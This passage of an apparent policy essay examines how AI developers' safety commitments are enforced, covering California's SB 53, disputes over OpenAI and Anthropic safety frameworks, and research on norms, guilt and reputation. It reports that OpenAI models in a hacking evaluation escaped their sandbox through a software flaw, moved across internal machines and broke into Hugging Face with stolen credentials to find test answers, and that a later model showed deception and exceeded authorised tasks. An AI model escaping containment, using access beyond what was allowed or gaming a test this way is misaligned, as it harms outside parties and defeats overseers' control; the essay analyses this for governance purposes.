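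Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether developers follow their frameworks, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 was an early test of the duty to comply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold, but took precautions because it could not rule it out.

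Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its frontier safety policy, a High rating triggers safeguards. Some protect against customers who misuse a model. Others, the misalignment safeguards, protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards the framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

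The release and the High rating were public, and OpenAI did not claim to have applied the disputed safeguards. The parties disagreed about what the framework meant and what the model could do.

OpenAI has some support on the first point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but qualifies this with "probably". So a careful reader was unsure about the text long before anyone had a stake in what it meant. The same summary ties these safeguards to large-scale use within OpenAI rather than to public release. If that is right, outsiders could not observe what triggered the duty. But OpenAI had ten months to fix the wording. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the documents ambiguous, and pointed out that OpenAI could have updated the framework before the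 release.

Autonomy was no easier to assess. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had classed long-range autonomy as a research category, and the company was still developing evaluations for it. OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive test and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that the model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, which it said suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, run by the security firm Irregular. Neither result establishes whether the model has long-range autonomy, because there is no agreed threshold for it.

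OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of its test. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated any. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy. This seems the stronger part of its case, since a precautionary policy loses much of its value if the developer can drop the precaution for one of two conditions.

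A court could still decide such a case. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a sincere misreading of the framework might not excuse OpenAI for failing to comply with it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against its drafter, which would favour the state, but they are also reluctant to impose penalties under unclear texts. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

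### Why the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. The models were working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in this service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and got in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before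 OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model count only if somebody is killed or injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the Act defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack apparently injured nobody and came nowhere near these figures.

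The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That reading is open to doubt, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive their developer. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that escaping through a software flaw was deceptive and that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

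The gap was partly deliberate, since the late amendments to SB 53 had also limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face attack quite well, but it is narrow and would not obviously cover a model that damaged only OpenAI's own systems.

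### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

California alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping. It also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

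The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and the state calls these assurances misleading. This claim resembles enforcing a safety commitment, since the state compares what OpenAI said about its testing with what happened. The state also claims a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and a court could accept that argument even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

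California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer separately, as California courts have sometimes done. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is asking for an injunction ordering the company to change how it tests models. An injunction could matter more than the fines, because a judge can replace a vague duty of care with specific instructions and punish the company for disobeying them.

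The state had trouble getting evidence even with legal power to demand it. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and served the subpoena in late September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. Bonta's office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

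OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Pusateri also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If other labs have the same problem, OpenAI may be no more careless than they are, but that doesn't answer the charge that it misdescribed its own controls.

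No court has yet ruled on any of these claims. If the case proceeds, the state can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to order the company to hand over records. The attack should be fairly easy to prove, since Hugging Face has its own evidence and OpenAI has acknowledged what happened. It will be harder to prove that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, because this depends on what particular people understood before July.

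### How a developer can rewrite its promise

A developer can also change a promise it finds inconvenient. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined ASL-4 as promised.

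Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", tests for whether a model was approaching the next level, and that these were still missing. Anthropic did not include the dropped promise in its main list of revisions, although it discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

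Anthropic therefore seems to have broken its 2023 promise but not the policy in force in 2025. The spokesperson denied that the company could change its policy at will, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with a trust set up to hold the company accountable. This procedure may prevent hasty changes, but everyone involved belongs to Anthropic or to a body Anthropic created. Obsolete accepted that a company should update its policy as it learns more, but objected to presenting an abandoned promise as a mere update. The objection is especially strong here because Anthropic was supposed to define ASL-4 early so that the next set of requirements would be settled before a finished model created pressure to weaken them.

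Futurism reported a much larger change in version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its central commitment to stop training and withhold a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research. It also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the change was a U-turn.

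Futurism called Anthropic's argument about competitors a spurious excuse for abandoning the promise that had set the company apart. It also noted that the Pentagon was then threatening to cut Anthropic off unless it loosened restrictions on military use. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since a company would probably begin such a revision well before announcing it. The argument about competitors may be correct. But a promise to stop unilaterally is tested only when others continue, so a company that withdraws it because others are continuing has shown that it would not have kept the promise in the situation it was made for.

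SB 53 does little to prevent such changes. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither needs the state's approval. OpenAI could apparently have avoided the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by adding a sentence about autonomy to its framework before the release.

This limits what penalties can achieve. Suppose again that a breach is worth $10 million, and that rewriting the promise would cost the developer $1 million in lost trust. Even if a breach were certain to bring a $200 million fine, the developer would rewrite the promise, because that costs less than complying or paying the fine. Higher fines might encourage developers to rewrite their promises sooner.

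### Breaches that the law handles well

Even if a developer changes its promises for the future, its statements about the past remain true or false. If it reports that it tested a model for three weeks but its logs show only four days of testing, a court can find the statement false without deciding how much testing is adequate. SB 53 requires developers that redact published documents to keep the unredacted information for five years, so some of the evidence should survive.

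Older consumer laws also cover false statements. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes suits that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. "Safe" is much vaguer than "three weeks", so those cases will probably depend more on expert evidence.

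Honest mistakes are harder to punish. If a developer had an undiscovered leak like Anthropic's or OpenAI's and told the public in good faith that graders never saw its models' reasoning, SB 53 would excuse the statement unless failing to check first was unreasonable.

A missed filing is even easier to prove, because the agency knows whether it received the summary. A failure to report an incident is harder to prove, because the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that monitors its models badly may discover very few.

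Outsiders can sometimes fill that gap. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and good reason to complain. Reuters reported that AI companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. But when a developer shortens a round of tests, nobody outside the company is harmed unless the model later does damage, and until then the only witnesses are usually the developer's own staff.

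## How internalised norms restrain people whom nobody is watching

Conscience restrains some people much more than others. *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?* (Cooter 2000) measures how far people have internalised a duty by how much they would give up to fulfil it without any outside reward. Someone who would give up nothing obeys the law only to avoid its penalties, like the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes.

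Suppose a manager will get a $50,000 bonus if a model's safety tests finish on time, and can guarantee that by running sham tests instead. If she does, there is a 5% chance that someone will prove it, which would cost her $400,000 in lost salary and prospects, or $20,000 on average. Let *G* be the most she would pay to avoid having faked the tests. She runs the real tests if *G* is more than $30,000, the bonus minus the average loss. If she then learns that the logs don't record what the tests did, the chance of proof falls to zero and only her conscience restrains her. She now runs the real tests only if *G* is more than $50,000, so a manager with a *G* of $60,000 still would.

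But for a bonus of $100,000, the manager would fake the tests even with the 5% risk of proof. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) point out in *Norms in Law and Economics* that more people will break a norm if the gain from breaking it rises and the guilt stays the same.

Shavell (2002), in *Law Versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, compares legal and moral incentives by the size and likelihood of their sanctions and the information they require. Guilt is a likely sanction because wrongdoers know what they did, but it can be a small one, because a person with a weak conscience feels little however much harm the act does. Kaplow and Shavell add that guilt takes effort to instil, that people can feel only so much of it, and that it often has to attach to whole groups of acts. Few employees will feel guilty about missing a review date in a frontier safety policy, though they are more likely to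 feel guilty about breaking a broad norm, such as not misleading people about danger.

Breaches of broad norms are easier to excuse. If the manager replaces three weeks of tests with one week and believes there is a one in four chance that this is inadequate, a *G* of $60,000 deters the manager only as much as about $15,000 would. Guilt also doesn't prevent breaches that nobody notices, such as the accidental exposure of chains of thought to graders.

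### Guilt, esteem and fear of punishment

Employees may test a model carefully for different reasons, which become apparent only when circumstances change. An employee who fears dismissal or a lawsuit has reason to be careful only while a breach could be proved. One who wants colleagues' respect has reason to be careful as long as those colleagues could recognise a breach, even if they couldn't prove it. One who would feel guilty about a breach has reason to be careful even when working alone.

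McAdams and Rasmusen stress that esteem depends on what people believe others think of them, so someone can avoid disapproval by misbehaving in secret and gain esteem by fooling others. They distinguish esteem and guilt from shame, which they define as the pain of falling short of other people's standards. A person can feel shame without sharing those standards and without anyone knowing what happened.

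Posner and Rasmusen's *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (1999) mostly uses "shame" to mean the pain of having others find out that one has broken a norm. They suggest that parents may have more reason to instil this kind of shame than guilt, because a child who feels it can still benefit from breaking norms undetected. Similarly, an AI developer that gains from undetected breaches could prefer staff who dread embarrassing the company to staff who dread doing wrong. Both groups might speak about the importance of trust with equal feeling.

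### How people come to hold a norm as their own

The simplest way for a company to get conscientious staff is to select for conscience when hiring. Posner and Rasmusen give an example in which an employer pays a worker 40 for work worth 50, and the worker can steal 30 with no chance of being caught. An honest worker earns the employer 10, and a thief costs it 20. The employer should therefore hire only someone whose guilt from stealing would outweigh the 30 gained. The conscientious worker benefits too, because she gets the job and never feels the guilt, since she doesn't steal.

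The example assumes that the employer can judge a recruit's conscience, perhaps from school records, references and manner, and that the employer is the victim. When a developer cuts its safety testing, the likely victims are customers and the public, who have no part in hiring. A developer can select recruits who take its promises seriously, but it may select for other traits if it finds those promises inconvenient.

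Posner and Rasmusen trace guilt to schooling, deliberate moral teaching by parents and relatives, and, possibly most important, the example of adults and peers. A recruit who watches a respected senior colleague delay a launch over an odd test result learns that such results matter. If the colleague explains the result away instead, the recruit learns to do the same, even if the training course taught otherwise. Young lawyers similarly pick up many of their standards from senior lawyers.

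Cooter explains why self-interested adults might also change their own values. People can partly see one another's character, and they prefer honest partners. Someone who becomes more honest may therefore get better opportunities, and may end up better off by both their old values and their new ones. This depends on people who know each other well, such as friends and colleagues. Officials are too remote to judge most citizens' character, so the state mostly has to reward and punish acts. Self-interest can also lead people to adopt vices, and Cooter mentions an ambitious politician who might choose dishonesty because it brings power. Similarly, if an AI developer promotes whoever ships fastest, its ambitious staff have a reason to become comfortable with shortcuts.

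Doing the right thing is also often easier when others do it too. In Cooter's illustrative diagram, about 80% of people would give up something to do a civic duty and the rest would give up nothing. The tipping point is 20% participation. Below it, the burden on each person is too great, so people drop out until nobody takes part. Above it, others join until participation settles at 50%. When people come to care somewhat more about the duty, the tipping point falls to about 15% and the stable level rises to about 65%. Objecting to a rushed test schedule seems to have this structure, since a tester may look difficult when objecting alone but is hard to ignore when nine others object too. A small change in how much staff care could then have a large effect or almost none, depending on how close the team is to the tipping point.

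### Bankers and unobserved coin tosses

People also behave differently depending on which of their roles they have in mind. Someone may be scrupulous as a parent or neighbour but follow looser standards as a trader. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014) tested whether bankers became less honest when they thought about their profession.

Researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly divided them into two groups. One group answered seven questions about their work, such as what they did at the bank. The other answered unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online. Participants knew in advance which side would win each toss, and each win was worth about $20. To imitate the competitiveness of banking, the researchers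 paid only those whose winnings at least matched those of a randomly chosen participant in a pilot study.

The researchers could not identify individual cheats, but they could compare each group's reported wins with the 50% that honest reporting would produce on average. The group that had answered questions about television and the like reported 51.6% wins, which is consistent with honesty. The group that had thought about work reported 58.2%. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, that group reported about 16% of its losing tosses as wins. Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26% of its members cheated. Most of the bankers therefore seem to have passed up money they could have taken without risk of detection, which is good evidence that internalised norms restrain people.

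The evidence that banking culture weakened the norm is less secure. In its favour, reminding 133 employees in other industries of their jobs had no significant effect, nor did asking 222 students about banking, so thinking about money was probably not the cause. Bankers reminded of their jobs agreed more strongly that social status depends on financial success, but did not express a stronger desire to be the best. According to a University of Zurich summary of the research, 80 employees of other banks gave statistically similar results, but the findings do not establish that banking in general has a dishonest culture.

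Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the task with 620 bankers at a bank in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 at one in the Middle East, and found no significant effect of the reminder at either. At the Asia-Pacific bank, participants who did not know of such research reported an average of 5.3 wins out of ten after thinking about work, and 5.2 otherwise. Both groups reported more wins than expected from a fair coin, so some people cheated whether or not they had been thinking about work. Maurer also failed to confirm the original result in a small sample of German cooperative banks.

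In the later experiments, participants could win at most about $140, compared with $200 in the original, and the researchers said openly that they were studying professional norms. In the Middle East, it was also unclear whether the reminder had worked. The researchers checked by asking participants to complete word fragments, expecting those thinking about banking to turn "_ _ oker" into "broker", but many wrote "cooker", a common local word for a stove.

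The choice of banks matters more. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). They suspected that only banks with a sound culture had volunteered, and the original researchers agreed that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to do so. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because the first bank may have had a harmful culture and the other two may not. Nobody knows how common either kind of bank is. A similar experiment at AI developers would probably have the same problem, since the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

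### Oaths and signatures

Cohn and colleagues suggested that bankers might take a professional oath like that of doctors, though their summary acknowledged that its effect remained to be tested. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) have since tested honesty oaths in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they could gain real money by evading a tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, which 44 expert researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected, and others took none.

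Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the rest had no significant benefit. The best oath nearly halved evasion, which implies that evasion without an oath was a little over 17%. Experts predicted the results better than laypeople did, but neither group identified the most effective oaths. A developer that asked its staff to swear to test models honestly would therefore have only a rough idea of whether its wording would work.

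An oath taken just before a game can hardly instil a new norm. It more likely reminds people of a norm they already hold, or makes a lie harder to excuse. The experiment also gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts. An engineer who took an oath on joining a company might be tempted to lie three years later, under pressure from a manager and with shares at stake. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) cites the Dutch Banker's Oath as a real example, and notes that earlier studies of such oaths had mixed results.

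An earlier finding about a simpler way to encourage honesty did not hold up, which is a reason for caution about the oath study. In 2012, five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a tax or insurance form instead of at the bottom. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, who included all five original researchers, found no such effect in five related experiments or in a large repeat of one of the original experiments with a plan registered in advance (*Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End*, 2020). The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following year (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021) because of concerns that data were fabricated, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. Two of the five also co-wrote the oath study, so an independent repeat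 of it would be valuable.

### Fines that work as prices

In Cooter's diagrams, a penalty or reward changes people's incentive to do their duty but not their values. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, suggests that a penalty can also change how people see the duty. Their experiment covered ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. Lateness in those centres rose, settled at roughly twice its earlier level, and stayed there after the centres abolished the fine.

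The usual reading is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they had bought. Removing the fine did not bring the guilt back. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not involve conscience. Before the fine, parents could not be sure what the centre would do if they were often late. The small fine led them to believe that nothing worse was likely to happen. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. It also covered only ten centres and tested one very small fine, so it does not show what a fine of 200 shekels would have done.

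Either explanation could apply to AI developers. Managers might start to budget for California's penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and they would know from the cap that one violation could cost no more. But a day-care centre charged its fine automatically, like a fee, whereas California's Attorney General would have to sue a developer and publicly accuse it of breaking the law. That condemnation might strengthen the norm among staff. Penalties inside a company seem more likely to weaken the norm, because a compliance department could reduce a missed safety test to an entry on a form and a small deduction from a team's budget.

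### How Challenger's engineers came to accept damage

People can also drift away from a norm without deciding to break it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and the design made no allowance for gas damaging them.

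Engineers had found such damage as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the rings had enough safety margin, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. On the eve of the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the rings. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the objection. Vaughan concluded that the managers had not knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. They had largely followed the procedures, and the risk was acceptable by the standards that they and their colleagues had developed over several years, which leaves people in that position little to feel guilty about.

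Safety testing could deteriorate in the same way. Suppose a developer tests one model for 21 days, and its staff shorten the tests by a fifth for each new release because the last round found nothing serious. After seven more releases, the tests take 4.4 days. Nobody proposed a 79% cut, and an employee who joined halfway through never saw the original tests. Better tools may have made the shorter tests just as good, so the trend alone does not prove a decline. To find out, somebody would have to compare the latest tests with the first ones instead of the previous ones, which people rarely do unless a procedure requires it.

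### Harmful norms

Conscience can also undermine a safety commitment, because people feel guilty about breaking whatever norms they hold. An employee who has internalised loyalty may feel worse about embarrassing colleagues than about signing a weak safety report. AI developers have good reasons to require secrecy, including protecting model weights, but a strong sense of duty to keep secrets may stop an employee from telling an outsider about a breach.

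When Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally, it argued that pausing would let the least careful developers set the pace. An employee who sincerely believes this could run a shortened test with a clear conscience, and might feel guilty about delaying a release. The belief may be correct, but it also suits the company's commercial interests and would justify nearly any shortcut that kept the company ahead. Outsiders should therefore not take much comfort from the sincerity of a developer's staff unless they also know what the staff believe.

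### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

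OpenAI had a finished flagship model and a release date, and it held the model back. A company whose staff had internalised a norm against releasing unsafe models would behave this way. However, OpenAI also had strong outside reasons to do so. California was already investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, and another incident would have strengthened the state's case and brought more bad publicity. Customers also have little use for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have shelved the model for purely commercial reasons.

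OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is weak evidence about its leaders' motives. Suppose there was a 90% chance of that decision if they were acting on conviction, and an 80% chance if they were acting only on fear and commercial interest. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially thought both motives equally likely should now put the probability of conviction at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar result, because OpenAI was under so much pressure that it would probably have shelved the model either way. The decision is much better evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can affect a release, which is useful to know whatever the motive.

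The motive still matters for predicting what OpenAI will do later. If it acted from fear of the state, its restraint may weaken when the litigation ends, and may never have extended to conduct that the state cannot discover. Decisions made under less pressure would be better evidence, such as whether OpenAI held back models before July or applies the same standards to models that only its own staff use. But outsiders usually hear about such restraint from the company, which gains esteem by describing it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures about chains of thought are somewhat stronger evidence of conviction, since no outsider seemed likely to find those leaks. Even so, a company that expected a former employee to reveal the leaks eventually might have published them out of caution.

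OpenAI probably did not have a single motive. The people who ran the tests may have wanted to stop the release because they thought it was wrong, while executives may have agreed because they feared another lawsuit. An outsider who sees only the announcement cannot judge these motives, but colleagues who took part in the discussions could judge them fairly well from who raised the problem first and who gave way only after the lawyers spoke.

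## How reputation and exclusion punish without formal proof

Colleagues can impose non-legal sanctions, such as refusing to work with an offender, without convincing a judge. Panther (1998) points out in *Non-Legal Sanctions* that such penalties are possible only because people depend on things they have no legal right to. For example, an engineer has no legal right to a place on next year's best project, so her colleagues can leave her out without having to prove anything.

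The threat of exclusion restrains a developer only if someone notices the breach and tells others, the others believe it, and enough of them stop cooperating with the developer.

### Where the process breaks down

Only people who are close to the work and know how it normally goes are likely to notice a contextual breach. A developer can make this group smaller by dividing the work so that no team sees all of it.

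Someone who notices a breach also needs a reason to speak. An employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement, own shares that would fall on the news, or like the people involved. Much also gets lost in the retelling, because it is easier to repeat "They cut the tests short" than to explain why the shorter tests were inadequate.

Listeners are more likely to believe an accuser who has been right before and would suffer for being wrong. A rival's employee has an obvious motive to spread a false story, and an anonymous accuser risks nothing by spreading one.

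If only half the field avoids an engineer, she can work for the other half. People who hear about a breach therefore care whether others will punish it too, which makes a breach easier to punish when it is clear what counts as one. Everyone can agree that a company failed to publish a promised report. If it published a thin one, readers will disagree about whether it was detailed enough, and none of them can count on the others to join in punishing the company.

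These losses multiply, so even fairly reliable steps can let many offenders escape. If someone notices a breach 90% of the time, and telling others, being believed and getting them to withdraw each work 80% of the time, the offender suffers in only 46% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Panther observes that formal models usually deal with information problems by assuming that everyone can see a breach. Such models leave out most of what makes AI developers' promises hard to enforce.

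### Who pays for punishing

Punishing someone usually means giving something up. A customer who drops a developer may have to use a worse model, and an engineer who refuses its job offer may earn less elsewhere. Suppose each person who refuses loses 1 unit, and each refusal discourages future breaches, bringing 5 units of benefit shared equally among a field of 100 people. The person who refuses gets back only 0.05 units. Everyone would gain if all 100 refused, but each does better by leaving it to the others, which economists call a free-rider problem. Posner and Rasmusen add in *Creating and Enforcing Norms* that nobody can claim credit for creating a norm, so people have even less reason to work for one than for a law.

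People will avoid an offender without outside pressure if doing so protects them. A merchant who expects a buyer not to pay will refuse to sell on credit, whatever other merchants do. But when a developer skips safety tests, the danger falls mostly on the public, and a customer who keeps buying its model may lose nothing. A group can also punish members who keep dealing with the offender, as some formal models assume, but it then has to find out who those members are and whether they knew about the breach.

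People sometimes punish others even at a loss to themselves, provided the loss is small. *Coexistence of Social Norms based on In- and Out-group Interactions* (2007) concludes that sanctions will enforce a norm only if punishers lose much less than the people they punish. In its model, when one member of a group of 20 breaks the norm, each of the other 19 loses a little, and the offender loses 19 times as much as any one of them.

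Punishing can also benefit the punisher. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people often sanction others to show that they belong to a group that follows the norm. This is especially common on social media, where joining in takes one press of the "share" button. This motive partly solves the free-rider problem, but a person who mainly wants to display loyalty has little reason to check whether the accusation is true.

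### What makes a good name worth keeping

A simple model of repeated dealing shows how these difficulties affect deterrence. Good standing in a group brings a member *v* in each period. The discount factor *d* is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. It is below 1 because people prefer to have things sooner and because the relationship may end. The group mistakenly expels an honest member with probability *f* in each period, and an expelled member gets nothing from then on. The value of good standing to an honest member, *V*, is therefore this period's *v* plus the discounted chance of still being a member in the next:

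*V* = *v* + *d*(1 − *f*)*V*, so *V* = *v* / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*)).

A breach brings an immediate gain of *g* but raises the probability of expulsion from *f* to *q*. This reduces the offender's expected future benefits by *d*(*q* − *f*)*V*, so the threat of expulsion deters the breach when *g* is at most that amount.

Suppose *v* is 2, *d* is 0.9 and *g* is 10. If the group never expels an innocent member, good standing is worth 20, and the group has to expel about 56% of offenders to deter a breach. If it expels 5% of innocent members each period, good standing is worth only 13.8, and it has to expel about 86% of offenders. If it expels more than about 7.4% of innocent members each period, even expelling every offender won't deter a breach.

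False accusations weaken deterrence partly because honest members can be punished too, so they gain less by staying honest. This accounts for only 5 of the 30 percentage points between 56% and 86%. The other 25 come from the fall in the value of membership. A member who expects to lose her good name eventually, whatever she does, has less reason to give up a large gain today to protect it.

A group that acts on weaker rumours to catch more offenders may therefore reduce deterrence. If it expels 60% of offenders and no innocent members, a member who commits a breach loses 10.8 in future benefits on average, which is enough to deter. If it acts on weaker rumours and expels 80% of offenders but also 5% of innocent members, the average loss falls to 9.3.

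Exclusion also deters only those who care enough about the future. If *d* falls to 0.8 and the group makes no mistakes, good standing is worth 10, and an offender who is certain to be expelled loses only 8. Someone about to retire, or a developer that thinks the next year will decide the whole competition, may value the future this little.

### Diamond dealers in New York

Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied diamond dealers, who seldom use the courts. A handshake with the words "mazel u'broche" makes a sale binding, and the seller often lets the buyer take the stones and pay 30 or 60 days later. If the buyer doesn't pay, a New York court could take up to three years to give judgment, but the seller may need the money within weeks to buy more stones.

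The New York Diamond Dealers Club had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. Members had to bring their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, who received about 150 a year. The parties settled most of these in a compulsory conciliation stage. A losing member who paid promptly could keep the dispute officially secret. If the member did not pay within ten working days, the club posted the decision and the member's picture in its rooms and informed the other diamond exchanges in a twenty-member world federation. Bernstein writes that this could put a dealer out of business almost instantly.

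Gossip among dealers was fairly reliable, partly because they met at the club, traded with the same people for years, and often belonged to the same Orthodox Jewish community. Brokers also made a point of knowing who was trustworthy. Members who felt that baseless gossip had harmed them posted rebuttals on the club's notice boards, and arbitrators could penalise false accusations. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it and apologised. The arbitrators still ordered him to make a full public apology and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. In the model's terms, such penalties keep *f* low, though they may also silence people who have good grounds for suspicion but no proof.

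Exclusion was a serious punishment because dealers needed the club's network. Club members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States, and a disgraced dealer could not simply move to another exchange. A rabbinical court could also ban an Orthodox dealer from the religious community.

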